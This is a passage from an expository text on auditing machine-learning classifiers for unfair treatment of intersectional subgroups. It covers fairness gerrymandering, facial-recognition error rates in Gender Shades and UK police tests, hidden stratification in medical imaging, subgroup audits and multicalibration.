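| Black | 100 of 250 (40%) | 0 of 250 (0%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| White | 0 of 250 (0%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
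| Both races | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

Each race and each sex has a false positive rate of 20%, so an audit that checked one attribute at a time would find no gap. But an honest Black woman has a 40% chance of being investigated, while an honest Black man has a 0% chance.

The example adapts one from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2022), in which a classifier gives a positive decision to every Black man and every white woman and to nobody else. Kearns and colleagues named the problem after drawing electoral districts to favour one side, but the problem can also arise by accident. They trained a model on crime data to have similar false positive rates for 36 groups, each defined by one attribute, and still found a subgroup defined by several attributes with a substantially different rate.

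Single-attribute results cannot rule this out. Suppose the false positive rate is *r* for each race and each sex overall, but *r* + *d* for Black women. If the four subgroups are the same size, Black men must have a rate of *r* − *d* to keep the average for Black people at *r*. White women must also have *r* − *d*, to keep the average for women at *r*, and white men must then have *r* + *d*. The audit measures only *r*, so when *r* is 20%, the rate for Black women could be anything from 0% to 40%.

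Adding attributes widens the range of rates that the combinations can have. If a third attribute divides each of the four subgroups in half, one of the eight combinations could have a rate of 80% while each group defined by a single attribute stayed at 20%. If a fourth attribute halves them again, one combination could reach 100%.

### From discrimination law to face analysis

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described this problem in 1989, in the article that introduced the term "intersectionality". One of her main examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off its newest workers. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had long employed white women. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. Crenshaw argued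 that the law therefore protected Black women only when their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru applied the idea to software in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from recognising who the person is. Existing sets of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. The programs made these errors:

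| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Checking one attribute at a time would have revealed a problem here, unlike in the insurance example, but would have understated it. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, which are about half and three-fifths, respectively, of its error rate for darker-skinned women.

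Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit later in 2018, after all three companies had updated their programs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The difference suggests, but does not prove, that public criticism prompted the first three companies to act.

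Later audits examined software that recognises individuals. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 such algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Differences can be even larger between groups defined by several attributes. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software, quotes a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system in March 2025. That system made false matches 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

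### The British police tests

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face, such as one from a security camera. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), a government account of how the system works. The software gives each custody photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained user and an investigating officer then compare the faces.

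The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) describes a test of this software, which Cognitec made. The laboratory used about ten photographs of each of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and one of three ethnic groups. The database contained another photograph of the person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

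The laboratory measured two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone who is not in the database that return anybody at all. Raising the threshold lowers both:

| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate |
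|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The laboratory compared false positives between groups at a threshold of 0.8. It compared true positives at 0.9, where there were no false positives for anyone:

| | False positive identification rate at 0.8 | True positive identification rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
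| Black subjects | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian subjects | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White subjects | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The 5.5% figure for Black subjects averages a very high rate for women and a very low rate for men, so it describes neither group. Almost all the false positives came from searches for women. Among Asian subjects, however, men had more false positives than women, though the difference was not statistically significant.

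Which subgroup fares worst also depends on which rate is compared. Black women had the most false positives at a threshold of 0.8, but Black men had the lowest true positive rate at 0.9, though their difference from Black women at that threshold was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The two errors also harm different people, since a false positive can make an innocent person in the database a suspect, while a missed match mainly harms the victims of a crime that stays unsolved.

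Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The test included only 60 Black women, so the 95% interval for their false positive rate runs from about 5% to 15%. Taking ten photographs of each woman added less information than recruiting more women would have, because a face that resembles a stranger's in one photograph probably does in others. The 0.1% rate for white women amounts to about one false positive in 800 searches. The ratio of almost 100 between the false positive rates for Black and white women could therefore easily have been 50 or 200.

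The laboratory did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. The gap in false positives between Black women and Black men (p < 0.001) would remain significant after such a correction, but the gap in true positives between white and Black subjects (p = 0.033) would not, even with a Bonferroni correction for only two tests.

How much these rates affect each group in practice depends on whom the police search for, because a false match usually has the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photograph. The laboratory calculated what would happen if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women would appear in about 1% of search photographs but make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7. White men would appear in 69% of the photographs and make up 29% of those matches. The shares of false matches come from a test database that, unlike the real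 one, has equal numbers from each group.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been wrong, but nobody has published how many.

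The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. However, *Summary* gives a true positive rate of over 99% at the operational setting, and the laboratory's test found rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are also large. Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, heard about it only in late November 2025 and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

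### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same 401 people (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). The highest score for a wrong match was 3,051 and the lowest for a right one was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for every group.

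Outside that range, the gaps returned. At a threshold with an overall false positive rate of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, although differences among the six combinations of sex and ethnicity were not significant. At a threshold with an overall true positive rate of 95%, the rate was 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men, a significant difference. With this algorithm, Black women had the worst observed rates on both measures.

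The system could still make errors in use despite its perfect score on this test. The laboratory found the error-free range from the test results, so a fair check would need new photographs. The search photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. The police database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match. Because the test included only 60 Black women, its results are consistent with up to 6% of Black women having at least one false match in a similar set of photographs.

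By late 2026, police forces had not yet adopted the new algorithm. In March, the minister Jones (2026) described a £26 million investment in a national system in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, and promised operational tests in the following months. She said that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, and the Home Office gives no guidance on it. In November, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using the algorithm in 2027. It described the algorithm as "without bias", which goes further than the laboratory's findings.

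The same announcement promised a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender or race. If the law requires only separate tests for each attribute, an algorithm could pass despite a large gap for one combination of these attributes. The old system remains in use. CaraComp reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that inspectors found some officers relying too heavily on possible matches.

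### Too many combinations, too few people

Six combinations of sex and ethnicity are few enough to test separately. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. An auditor who also checks partial combinations, such as disabled women of any race and age, has three options for each attribute: yes, no or either. That makes 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, groups, excluding the whole population.

By the earlier calculation, distinguishing a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 people with a negative outcome in each group. Covering all 1,024 combinations of the ten attributes would take about 700,000 such people, even if they were spread evenly. In reality they are spread unevenly. If a fifth of the population has each attribute, independently of the others, a sample of 100,000 will include about 10,700 people with none of the ten attributes and probably nobody with all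 ten.

In the standard research datasets, the combinations become too small much sooner. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training models with small subgroups, divides 4,522 people from a US income dataset into 228 combinations. The average combination has about 20 people, five of whom have a positive outcome, so one person can change its true positive rate by 20 percentage points.

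Small cells also produce false alarms. Suppose a fraud check wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in every cell, and an auditor has 20 honest claimants from each. Each cell has a 13% chance of having at least four of them flagged, an observed false positive rate of 20% or more. Among 1,024 cells, about 136 would show such a rate by chance.

If only a few combinations matter, the simplest solution is to choose them in advance and recruit enough people from each. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of photographs for this reason. Other methods are meant to get more information from existing data, but they all need further assumptions or lose some information.

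### Working from single-attribute results

Error rates for single attributes limit the possible rates for combinations. In the British test, the false positive rate was 5.5% for the 111 Black subjects, 60 of whom were women. Even if every false positive among Black subjects had come from a woman, the rate for Black women could not have exceeded 5.5% × 111/60, or 10.2%. The 198 men had an overall rate of 1.5%, so the rate for the 51 Black men could not have exceeded 1.5% × 198/51, or 5.8%. Black women must therefore have had a rate of at least 5.2% to bring the average for Black subjects up to 5.5%.

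These limits require only the group sizes and rates, but they quickly become too wide to be useful as the number of attributes grows. To get a single estimate, the auditor has to assume more. If sex and race are unrelated both among everyone tested and among the people flagged, then:

rate for Black women = rate for women × rate for Black people / overall rate

For the British test, the formula gives 3.8% × 5.5% / 2.7%, or 7.7%, against a measured rate of 9.9%. For Black men it gives 3.1%, about eight times the measured 0.4%. The formula fails because sex and race were strongly related among the false positives, where most of the women were Black and most of the men were Asian. In the insurance example it fails completely, predicting 20% for all four subgroups. Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau proved more general bounds that account for such relationships, but an auditor then has to estimate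 how strong the relationships are.

### Pooling estimates across cells

Another approach is to combine each cell's result with information from the others. A simple version is:

pooled rate = (*n* × cell's rate + *k* × overall rate) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of people in the cell, and *k* determines how strongly the estimate moves towards the overall rate. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 10%, *k* is 30 and the check flags 4 of the 20 people in a cell. The pooled rate is (4 + 0.1 × 30) / (20 + 30), or 14%, instead of 20%. If it flagged 400 of 2,000 people, the pooled rate would be 19.9%, because the estimate for a large cell depends mostly on its own data. Statisticians usually estimate *k* from the data, making it smaller when rates differ between cells by more than chance would explain.

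Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it assumes that an unmeasured cell is probably similar to the rest. If the true rate in the small cell is 20%, an estimate of 14% understates the gap by more than half. This is a serious drawback when an audit is meant to find unusual cells. Pooling towards the rate predicted from the separate effects of race, sex and age is usually better than pooling towards the overall rate, but it still understates any effect that appears only when the attributes combine.

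### Differential fairness

James Foulds and colleagues proposed differential fairness, which limits the ratio between any two cells. For every decision *y* and every pair of cells *i* and *j*:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = *y* | cell *i*) / P(Ŷ = *y* | cell *j*) ≤ e^ε

An ε of zero means that all cells have identical rates, and 0.69 means that no rate is more than twice another. This version compares selection rates, but it compares false positive rates if it is applied only to people with a negative outcome. If the limit holds for all 1,024 complete combinations, it also holds for the partial ones. For example, the rate for all women is an average of the rates in the cells that contain women, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates.

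One cell can determine the result. If a check flags none of the 20 people in a cell, its measured rate is zero and ε is infinite, even though a true rate of 10% would produce this result 12% of the time. Foulds and colleagues therefore add a small number, α, to the count of each decision. With α = 1, the cell's rate becomes 1/22, or 4.5%, and comparing it with a large cell at 10% gives ε = 0.8. With α = 0.1, the rate becomes 0.5% and ε is 3.0. The same data can therefore suggest a twofold or a twentyfold difference, depending on α. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) criticise the measure in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* because its value depends mainly on α when there are many attributes.

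### Counting only significant gaps

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calculates a 95% interval for the gap between each subgroup and everyone else. If the interval includes zero, chance could explain the gap, so it counts as zero. Otherwise, the gap counts as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. An earlier tool, SAFT, uses similar intervals but gives only a yes-or-no result for each subgroup, so it does not distinguish a small significant gap from a large one.

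Suppose the rate elsewhere is 10% and a check flags 20% of the people in a cell, an observed gap of 10 percentage points. If that is 4 of 20 people, the interval for their rate is 8% to 42%, which includes 10%, so the gap counts as zero. If it is 400 of 2,000, the interval is 18% to 22%, and the gap counts as about 8 points.

The paper also uses this idea in training, with a method called SAFER that mostly penalises gaps the data clearly support. On a small German credit dataset where almost no gap was significant, SAFER had a log loss of 0.53 (lower is better), about as good as an ordinary model's. A version that penalised every gap, including those that may have been noise, had a log loss of 0.69, the same as predicting a 50% chance for everyone.

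On five datasets, the researchers looked for models that at least halved the average significant gap in true positive rates. SAFER achieved this with a lower log loss than six other methods, although its lead on the German data was within the margin of error. The comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because the researchers judged every method by the measure SAFER was designed to reduce.

Like any audit that treats "no significant difference" as a pass, the method can miss real gaps. The paper acknowledges that a gap in a small subgroup may count as zero, in which case SAFER does little to reduce it. The measure is therefore more reliable for choosing which gaps to correct in a model than for certifying that the model treats every subgroup equally.

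### Which combinations deserve protection

Better statistics cannot settle which combinations of attributes matter. The judge in the General Motors case worried that letting Black women sue as a group would create a new protected class for every possible combination. In 1980 a US appeals court accepted that Black women could bring such a claim, but in 1986 another federal court limited claims based on combined attributes to two attributes. This limit keeps the number of groups manageable, but it is hard to defend morally, because a third attribute does not weaken the complaint of Black Muslim women whose employer mistreats them.

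Somebody still has to choose the protected attributes even when every combination of them is included, so the problem remains. Kearns and colleagues mention Facebook's former policy on hate speech, which protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes. The list included race and sex but not age, so the policy protected white men but not Black children, as ProPublica reported in 2017.

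The philosopher Youjin Kong argues that requiring equal rates across combinations forces auditors either to keep dividing groups without end or to stop at an arbitrary point, which leaves room for the gerrymandering they wanted to prevent. They cannot equalize rates for every possible subgroup, because a classifier is always wrong about the subgroup of people it misclassified. Kong also objects that the approach treats race and sex as columns in a table, whereas Crenshaw wrote about how racism and sexism work together. Equal error rates for Black women would not show that a system is free of either.

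One answer to the dilemma is to protect socially salient groups, a concept the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses to define discrimination. A group is salient if being seen as a member affects how others treat a person in many areas of life. Black women are a salient group, unlike left-handed people born on a Tuesday. This gives auditors a reason to stop subdividing groups, but it depends on somebody recognising the group. The General Motors court did not recognise Black women as a group with a claim of their own. A classifier can also disadvantage people nobody has singled out before, such as those with a rare accent and an old telephone.

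There is a separate dispute about whether auditors may ignore small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so a small subgroup counts only if its gap is very large. Suppose a fraud check flags 20% of honest claimants overall but flags everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of honest claimants. The weighted gap is 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 points. A gap of 1.6 points for half of honest claimants has the same weight. In both cases, the check wrongly flags eight more people per 1,000 honest claimants than it would if it flagged the subgroup at the overall rate.

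If only the total number of errors matters, the two cases are equally bad. But members of the small subgroup are certain to face an investigation, while members of the large one face a slightly higher risk. If fairness depends on the strength of each person's complaint, the small subgroup's case is much worse, yet weighting by size treats the two cases as equal.

Johannes Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the more finely an auditor divides people, the less the data can establish about any one group. A shortage of data is a good reason to be uncertain about how a small group is treated, but it does not make that treatment matter less. Němeček and colleagues accept that leaving out small subgroups is a failing of statistical methods, but still think it is worth checking every subgroup with enough data. An auditor who does this should list the combinations that could not be tested, so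 that readers don't assume they passed.

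## Searching for subgroups nobody named

An auditor who tests every combination of race, sex and age can still miss a badly served subgroup, because the errors may depend on other attributes. A fraud check might do badly only for claimants over 60 who moved house in the past year and have low incomes, and nobody would think to try those cut-offs together. Errors might also depend on which machine took an X-ray, which the hospital might not record. Sometimes the relevant feature, such as a medical device in the patient's chest, is plainly visible in the image but not listed in any database. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that developers can test a subset separately only if their records identify it.

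### Hidden subsets in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied diagnostic labels that cover several different kinds of case. Their main example is a model that detects collapsed lungs, which they tested on images from a large public collection of chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist who looked through the cases the model had missed noticed that many had no drain. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not:

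| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 |

The model had apparently learned to detect the treatment as well as the disease. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. This failure did not show in the overall AUC because most of the patients had already been treated. Comparing patients by race or sex would not have identified the cause.

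The researchers found smaller gaps in other images. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of them overall, but 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. The 90.0% figure is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, a model that separated normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Bad labels were one likely cause, since only 60% of the images with this disease were labeled abnormal.

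Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such subsets. A specialist can list the subtypes of a disease in advance and label them, which is how the researchers found the gaps in the hip and limb images. This takes a lot of work and misses any subtype the specialist does not think of. A specialist can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but might not notice a rare one.

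The third way is to have a program group similar cases and compare the groups' error rates. The researchers used k-means clustering, which sorted cases by the features the model computes just before its final decision. Among the collapsed-lung cases, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a doctor comparing the two would probably have seen the difference. The method failed on the limb images, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

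Once developers know about a subset, they can test it like any other group. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* gives separate results for chest X-rays with and without visible medical devices. Doctors working alone found 78% of lung opacities when a device was visible and 90% when none was. The version of the software tuned to miss as little as possible found 100% with a device visible and 97% without. A doctor's sense of which images are difficult is therefore an unreliable guide to where software will fail.

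Researchers have recently tried to improve the automatic search. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why clustering can miss failures. A network learns during training to ignore nuisance variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image, so its internal features may lack the information needed to separate the images it fails on. Tools that look for unusual images can also miss failures, because a small change in image quality can cause errors without making an image look unusual. The paper therefore uses the images' frequency patterns instead. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for exposing subgroups of medical images when the records needed to define them are missing or incomplete.

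### The subgroup audit

For tables of personal records, Kearns and colleagues proposed a more systematic search, the subgroup audit. The auditor first chooses a family of possible subgroups. The family might contain every combination of the recorded attributes, or every subgroup defined by a weighted sum of attributes, such as everyone for whom twice their age plus their years of education exceeds 130. The auditor then looks for the subgroup *g* in the family with the greatest unfairness, which for false positive rates is:

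unfairness of *g* = P(in *g* and Y = 0) × |FPR in *g* − overall FPR|

A subgroup's unfairness is the share of people tested who belong to it and have a negative outcome, multiplied by the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. A classifier passes if no subgroup's unfairness exceeds a limit, γ. If 10% of the people tested belong to a subgroup and have a negative outcome, and the subgroup's false positive rate is 26 percentage points above the overall rate, its unfairness is 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026.

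For each person, the auditor needs only the protected attributes, the true outcome and the classifier's decision. An outsider can therefore audit a credit score without knowing what other data the company used.

Multiplying by subgroup size greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Measuring the false positive rate precisely in each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes took about 700,000 people. Under a standard bound, about 53,000 are enough to estimate the share of people who are both in a subgroup and wrongly flagged to within one percentage point, for all 1,024 combinations at once, with 95% confidence. Adding the partial combinations raises the number of subgroups to 59,048 but the number of people needed only to about 73,000, because the number of people grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. The estimates are less useful for small subgroups, because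 an error of one point is trivial for a subgroup that makes up half the population but is twice the size of one that makes up 0.5%.

### Why the search is hard

With enough data, the remaining problem is computing time. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst subgroup is essentially as hard as the well-known machine learning problem of predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes.

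For example, suppose everyone tested is an honest claimant and the fraud check flags half of them. One subgroup contains 20% of the claimants, and the check flags 80% of its members, 30 percentage points above the overall rate. The subgroup's unfairness is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Since the overall rate is 50%, the check flags 42.5% of everyone else.

Now suppose someone has to guess the check's decisions knowing only who belongs to the subgroup. They guess "flagged" for members and "not flagged" for everyone else:

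correct guesses = 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 57.5% = 62%

That is 12 percentage points better than chance, or exactly twice the subgroup's unfairness. The same relation holds for every subgroup when the check flags half of all claimants, provided the guesser reverses the guesses for a subgroup with a low rate. The subgroup with the greatest unfairness therefore gives the best guesses. The proof extends this idea in both directions, so a fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other.

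Learning theorists call the prediction problem agnostic learning because it does not assume that any rule in the family is right about everyone. Earlier work had shown that it is computationally hard even for simple families, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. So under standard assumptions, no program can quickly find a badly treated subgroup in every dataset.

This result is about the worst case. Methods such as logistic regression have no worst-case guarantee but often predict well on real data, and a method that predicts a classifier's decisions well on a dataset can also audit the classifier on that dataset. With ten attributes, a computer can check all 59,048 combinations. Auditing becomes difficult with more attributes, or with subgroups defined by weighted sums, because there are too many subgroups to list.

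An audit that finds a badly treated subgroup therefore deserves more trust than one that finds none. Anyone can confirm the gap by counting, but finding no such subgroup could mean either that the classifier is acceptable or that the search was too weak.

### Training against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also built the audit into training. Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training keeps a separate penalty for each group, which becomes impractical with millions of subgroups. The new method adds penalties only for the subgroups that an auditing program finds. It runs in rounds:

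1. The learner, an ordinary training program, produces a classifier without any penalties.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness. If that exceeds γ, it puts a fixed penalty on the subgroup.
3. The learner averages the penalties from all the rounds so far and trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus the penalties.
4. The auditor searches again, this time for the subgroup treated worst on average by all the classifiers trained so far.
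5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the error and unfairness settle down.

As in Agarwal and colleagues' method, penalties only change how much each mistake counts, and the organisation picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each new person. The researchers set the fixed penalty at 10, so a subgroup the auditor chose in one round out of ten would have an average penalty of 1.

Without averaging, the learner could concentrate on the latest complaint and fix one subgroup while harming another. Kearns and colleagues proved that, with a perfect learner and a perfect auditor, the averaging procedure eventually approaches the most accurate classifier within the limit. They did not prove how many rounds it takes. A more complicated version that adds random noise to the learner's choices has such a proof, but they used the simpler one in their experiments.

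### The Communities and Crime experiment

The main test used Communities and Crime, a dataset on 1,994 U.S. communities. The model predicts whether a community is among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a false positive is a lower-crime community that the model labels high-crime. Most of the 18 protected attributes concern race. They include the share of residents from each racial group, average incomes by race and the racial make-up of the police force.

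In an early version of their paper, Kearns and colleagues reported their test on 36 single-attribute groups, two for each attribute. The subgroup the audit found had a weight of 0.674 and a false positive rate 26 percentage points, or 61%, above the overall rate. These figures cannot all be right. If two-thirds of the lower-crime communities had a rate 26 points above the overall rate, the overall rate would have to be at least 54%, but an increase of 61% implies that it was about 43%. The final version of the paper leaves the test out.

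A follow-up study by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, provides better evidence. It compared their method with one that equalises false positive rates only for single attributes, using four datasets on crime, law students, incomes and school performance. On three of them, the single-attribute method left much more unfairness between subgroups. On the law-student data it did almost as well as theirs, so equalising rates for single attributes sometimes protects subgroups too.

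On Communities and Crime, the new method reduced the greatest unfairness it could find from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a subgroup of size 10%, that means cutting the gap from 26 percentage points to less than 5. The model's error rose from 12% to 16%, compared with 30% for a model that labels every community as lower-crime. Removing all the unfairness the auditor could find raised the error to about 21%. On the school data, doing so raised the error by only two percentage points.

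Kearns and colleagues knew that their auditor might miss an unfairly treated subgroup, so they also ran an exhaustive search on a smaller problem. They used only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and checked 400 subgroups in every round. At first, 61% of these had an unfairness above 0.02, and mostly white communities had the higher false positive rates. By round 7, mostly Black communities had the higher rates, and by round 13 the pattern had reversed again. The swings then became smaller, and after about 1,300 rounds no subgroup had an unfairness above 0.0028.

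The researchers measured error and unfairness on the training data, so both could be worse for new cases. On the income data, the method had still not converged after about 180,000 rounds.

### A stronger search

Němeček and colleagues showed in 2026 that the original auditor can miss worse subgroups than the ones it finds. They used mixed-integer optimisation, which rules out many candidate subgroups at once and can sometimes prove that no worse one exists. They compared it with GerryFair, the software version of the original auditor, on samples of 50,000 people from five sets of Californian census data.

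Their search consistently found weighted-sum subgroups with notably greater unfairness than GerryFair did, and could do so even in five minutes. For subgroups defined by combinations of attributes, it also proved that it had found the worst one. One dataset had 12 protected attributes and about 56 million such subgroups. Němeček and colleagues conclude that GerryFair may pass a classifier that exceeds the unfairness limit. In this test they treated people's recorded outcomes as the decisions and compared selection rates, so the results measure how well each program searches, not how unfair any real model is.

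The researchers then used their search to train models under limits on false positive unfairness. No model needed constraints on more than 47 subgroups, because correcting the worst few brought the rest within the limit. The models lost little accuracy. On new data, their unfairness slightly exceeded the limit, usually by less than half of it.

Němeček and colleagues prefer combinations of attributes to weighted sums, partly because people can understand the combinations. A hospital can act on a finding that its software fails women over 70 who live alone. A formula with 18 coefficients, which may cover parts of several unrelated groups, would be much harder to act on.

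### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed a similar idea for scores. Ordinary calibration within groups does not prevent redlining. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants from a poor neighbourhood would repay a loan, and the lender gives all 1,000 a score of 0.3. The score is calibrated for the neighbourhood. But 200 of the applicants have steady jobs, and 70% of those would repay, compared with only 20% of the others, who get the same score.

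Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance α, for every sufficiently large subgroup in a chosen family. For each subgroup *S* and score *v*:

|average outcome among members of *S* with score *v* − *v*| ≤ α

The subgroups can overlap and need not involve race, sex or any other protected attribute. If one of the subgroups is people with steady jobs in this neighbourhood, the lender's scores fail.

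A simple procedure corrects them:

1. Look for a subgroup and a score where the average outcome differs from the score by more than α.
2. Move those people's scores to the average outcome.
3. Repeat until no such subgroup remains.

In the example, the procedure raises the 200 scores to 0.7 and then lowers the other 800 to 0.2. Correcting one subgroup can upset the calibration of another that overlaps with it, but the process still has to end. Each correction reduces the total squared error by the number of people affected times the square of the change. Here the first correction reduces it by 200 × 0.4² = 32 and the second by 800 × 0.1² = 8, so the total falls from 210 to 170. It cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

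This also explains why multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any model's scores can be multicalibrated while raising their mean squared error by less than 6α, and that a large correction makes the scores more accurate. However, finding miscalibrated subgroups is as hard in the worst case as finding subgroups with unequal error rates, because both problems are equivalent to agnostic learning.

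Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, since even exact probabilities can produce unequal ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But anyone who treats a chance above 50% as a prediction of rain will be wrong about every dry day in A and none of the dry days in B. The mayor of A might complain that her city's dry days were as dry as B's, but nobody could have known in advance which days they would be.

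Proponents of multicalibration think unequal false positive rates can be acceptable. Tay–Sachs disease, for example, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic disorders should not lower Ashkenazi customers' risk scores to equalise false positive rates, nor should it give them all the same score. Multicalibration requires the company to look for differences in risk within each population, even if more Ashkenazi customers receive false alarms.

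Multicalibration gives a score that means the same thing in every subgroup in the family. This prevents the lender's tactic, but it depends on the available data. If the lender records only each applicant's neighbourhood, no procedure can identify the applicants with steady jobs. If past discrimination has lowered a group's wages, accurate scores will reflect the lower wages. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that an organisation may have good reason to correct for such injustice by equalising error rates. They suggest studying the effect of making scores multicalibrated and then applying Hardt and colleagues' adjustment.

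### Training without group labels

All the methods for tabular data described so far require recorded attributes that define the subgroups. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method that does not need them. The developer chooses only the size of the smallest group to protect. Training then minimises an upper limit on the average loss of any group at least that large, whoever its members are. In effect, the method ignores everyone whose loss is below a cut-off and weights each remaining person by how far their loss exceeds it.

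Its weakness is that a person's loss can be high because the record is wrong. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the model gives members of a poorly served minority a 55% chance of their true outcome, which is a log loss of about 0.6. Some other people have wrong labels. The model correctly gives their recorded outcome only a 5% chance, a loss of about 3. The weights are:

- member of the minority: 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1
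- person with a wrong label: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5

Each mislabeled person therefore counts 25 times as much as a member of the group the method is meant to help. If 2% of people are mislabeled and 10% belong to that group, the mislabeled people have five times as much total influence. Correctly labeled but very unusual cases cause the same problem.

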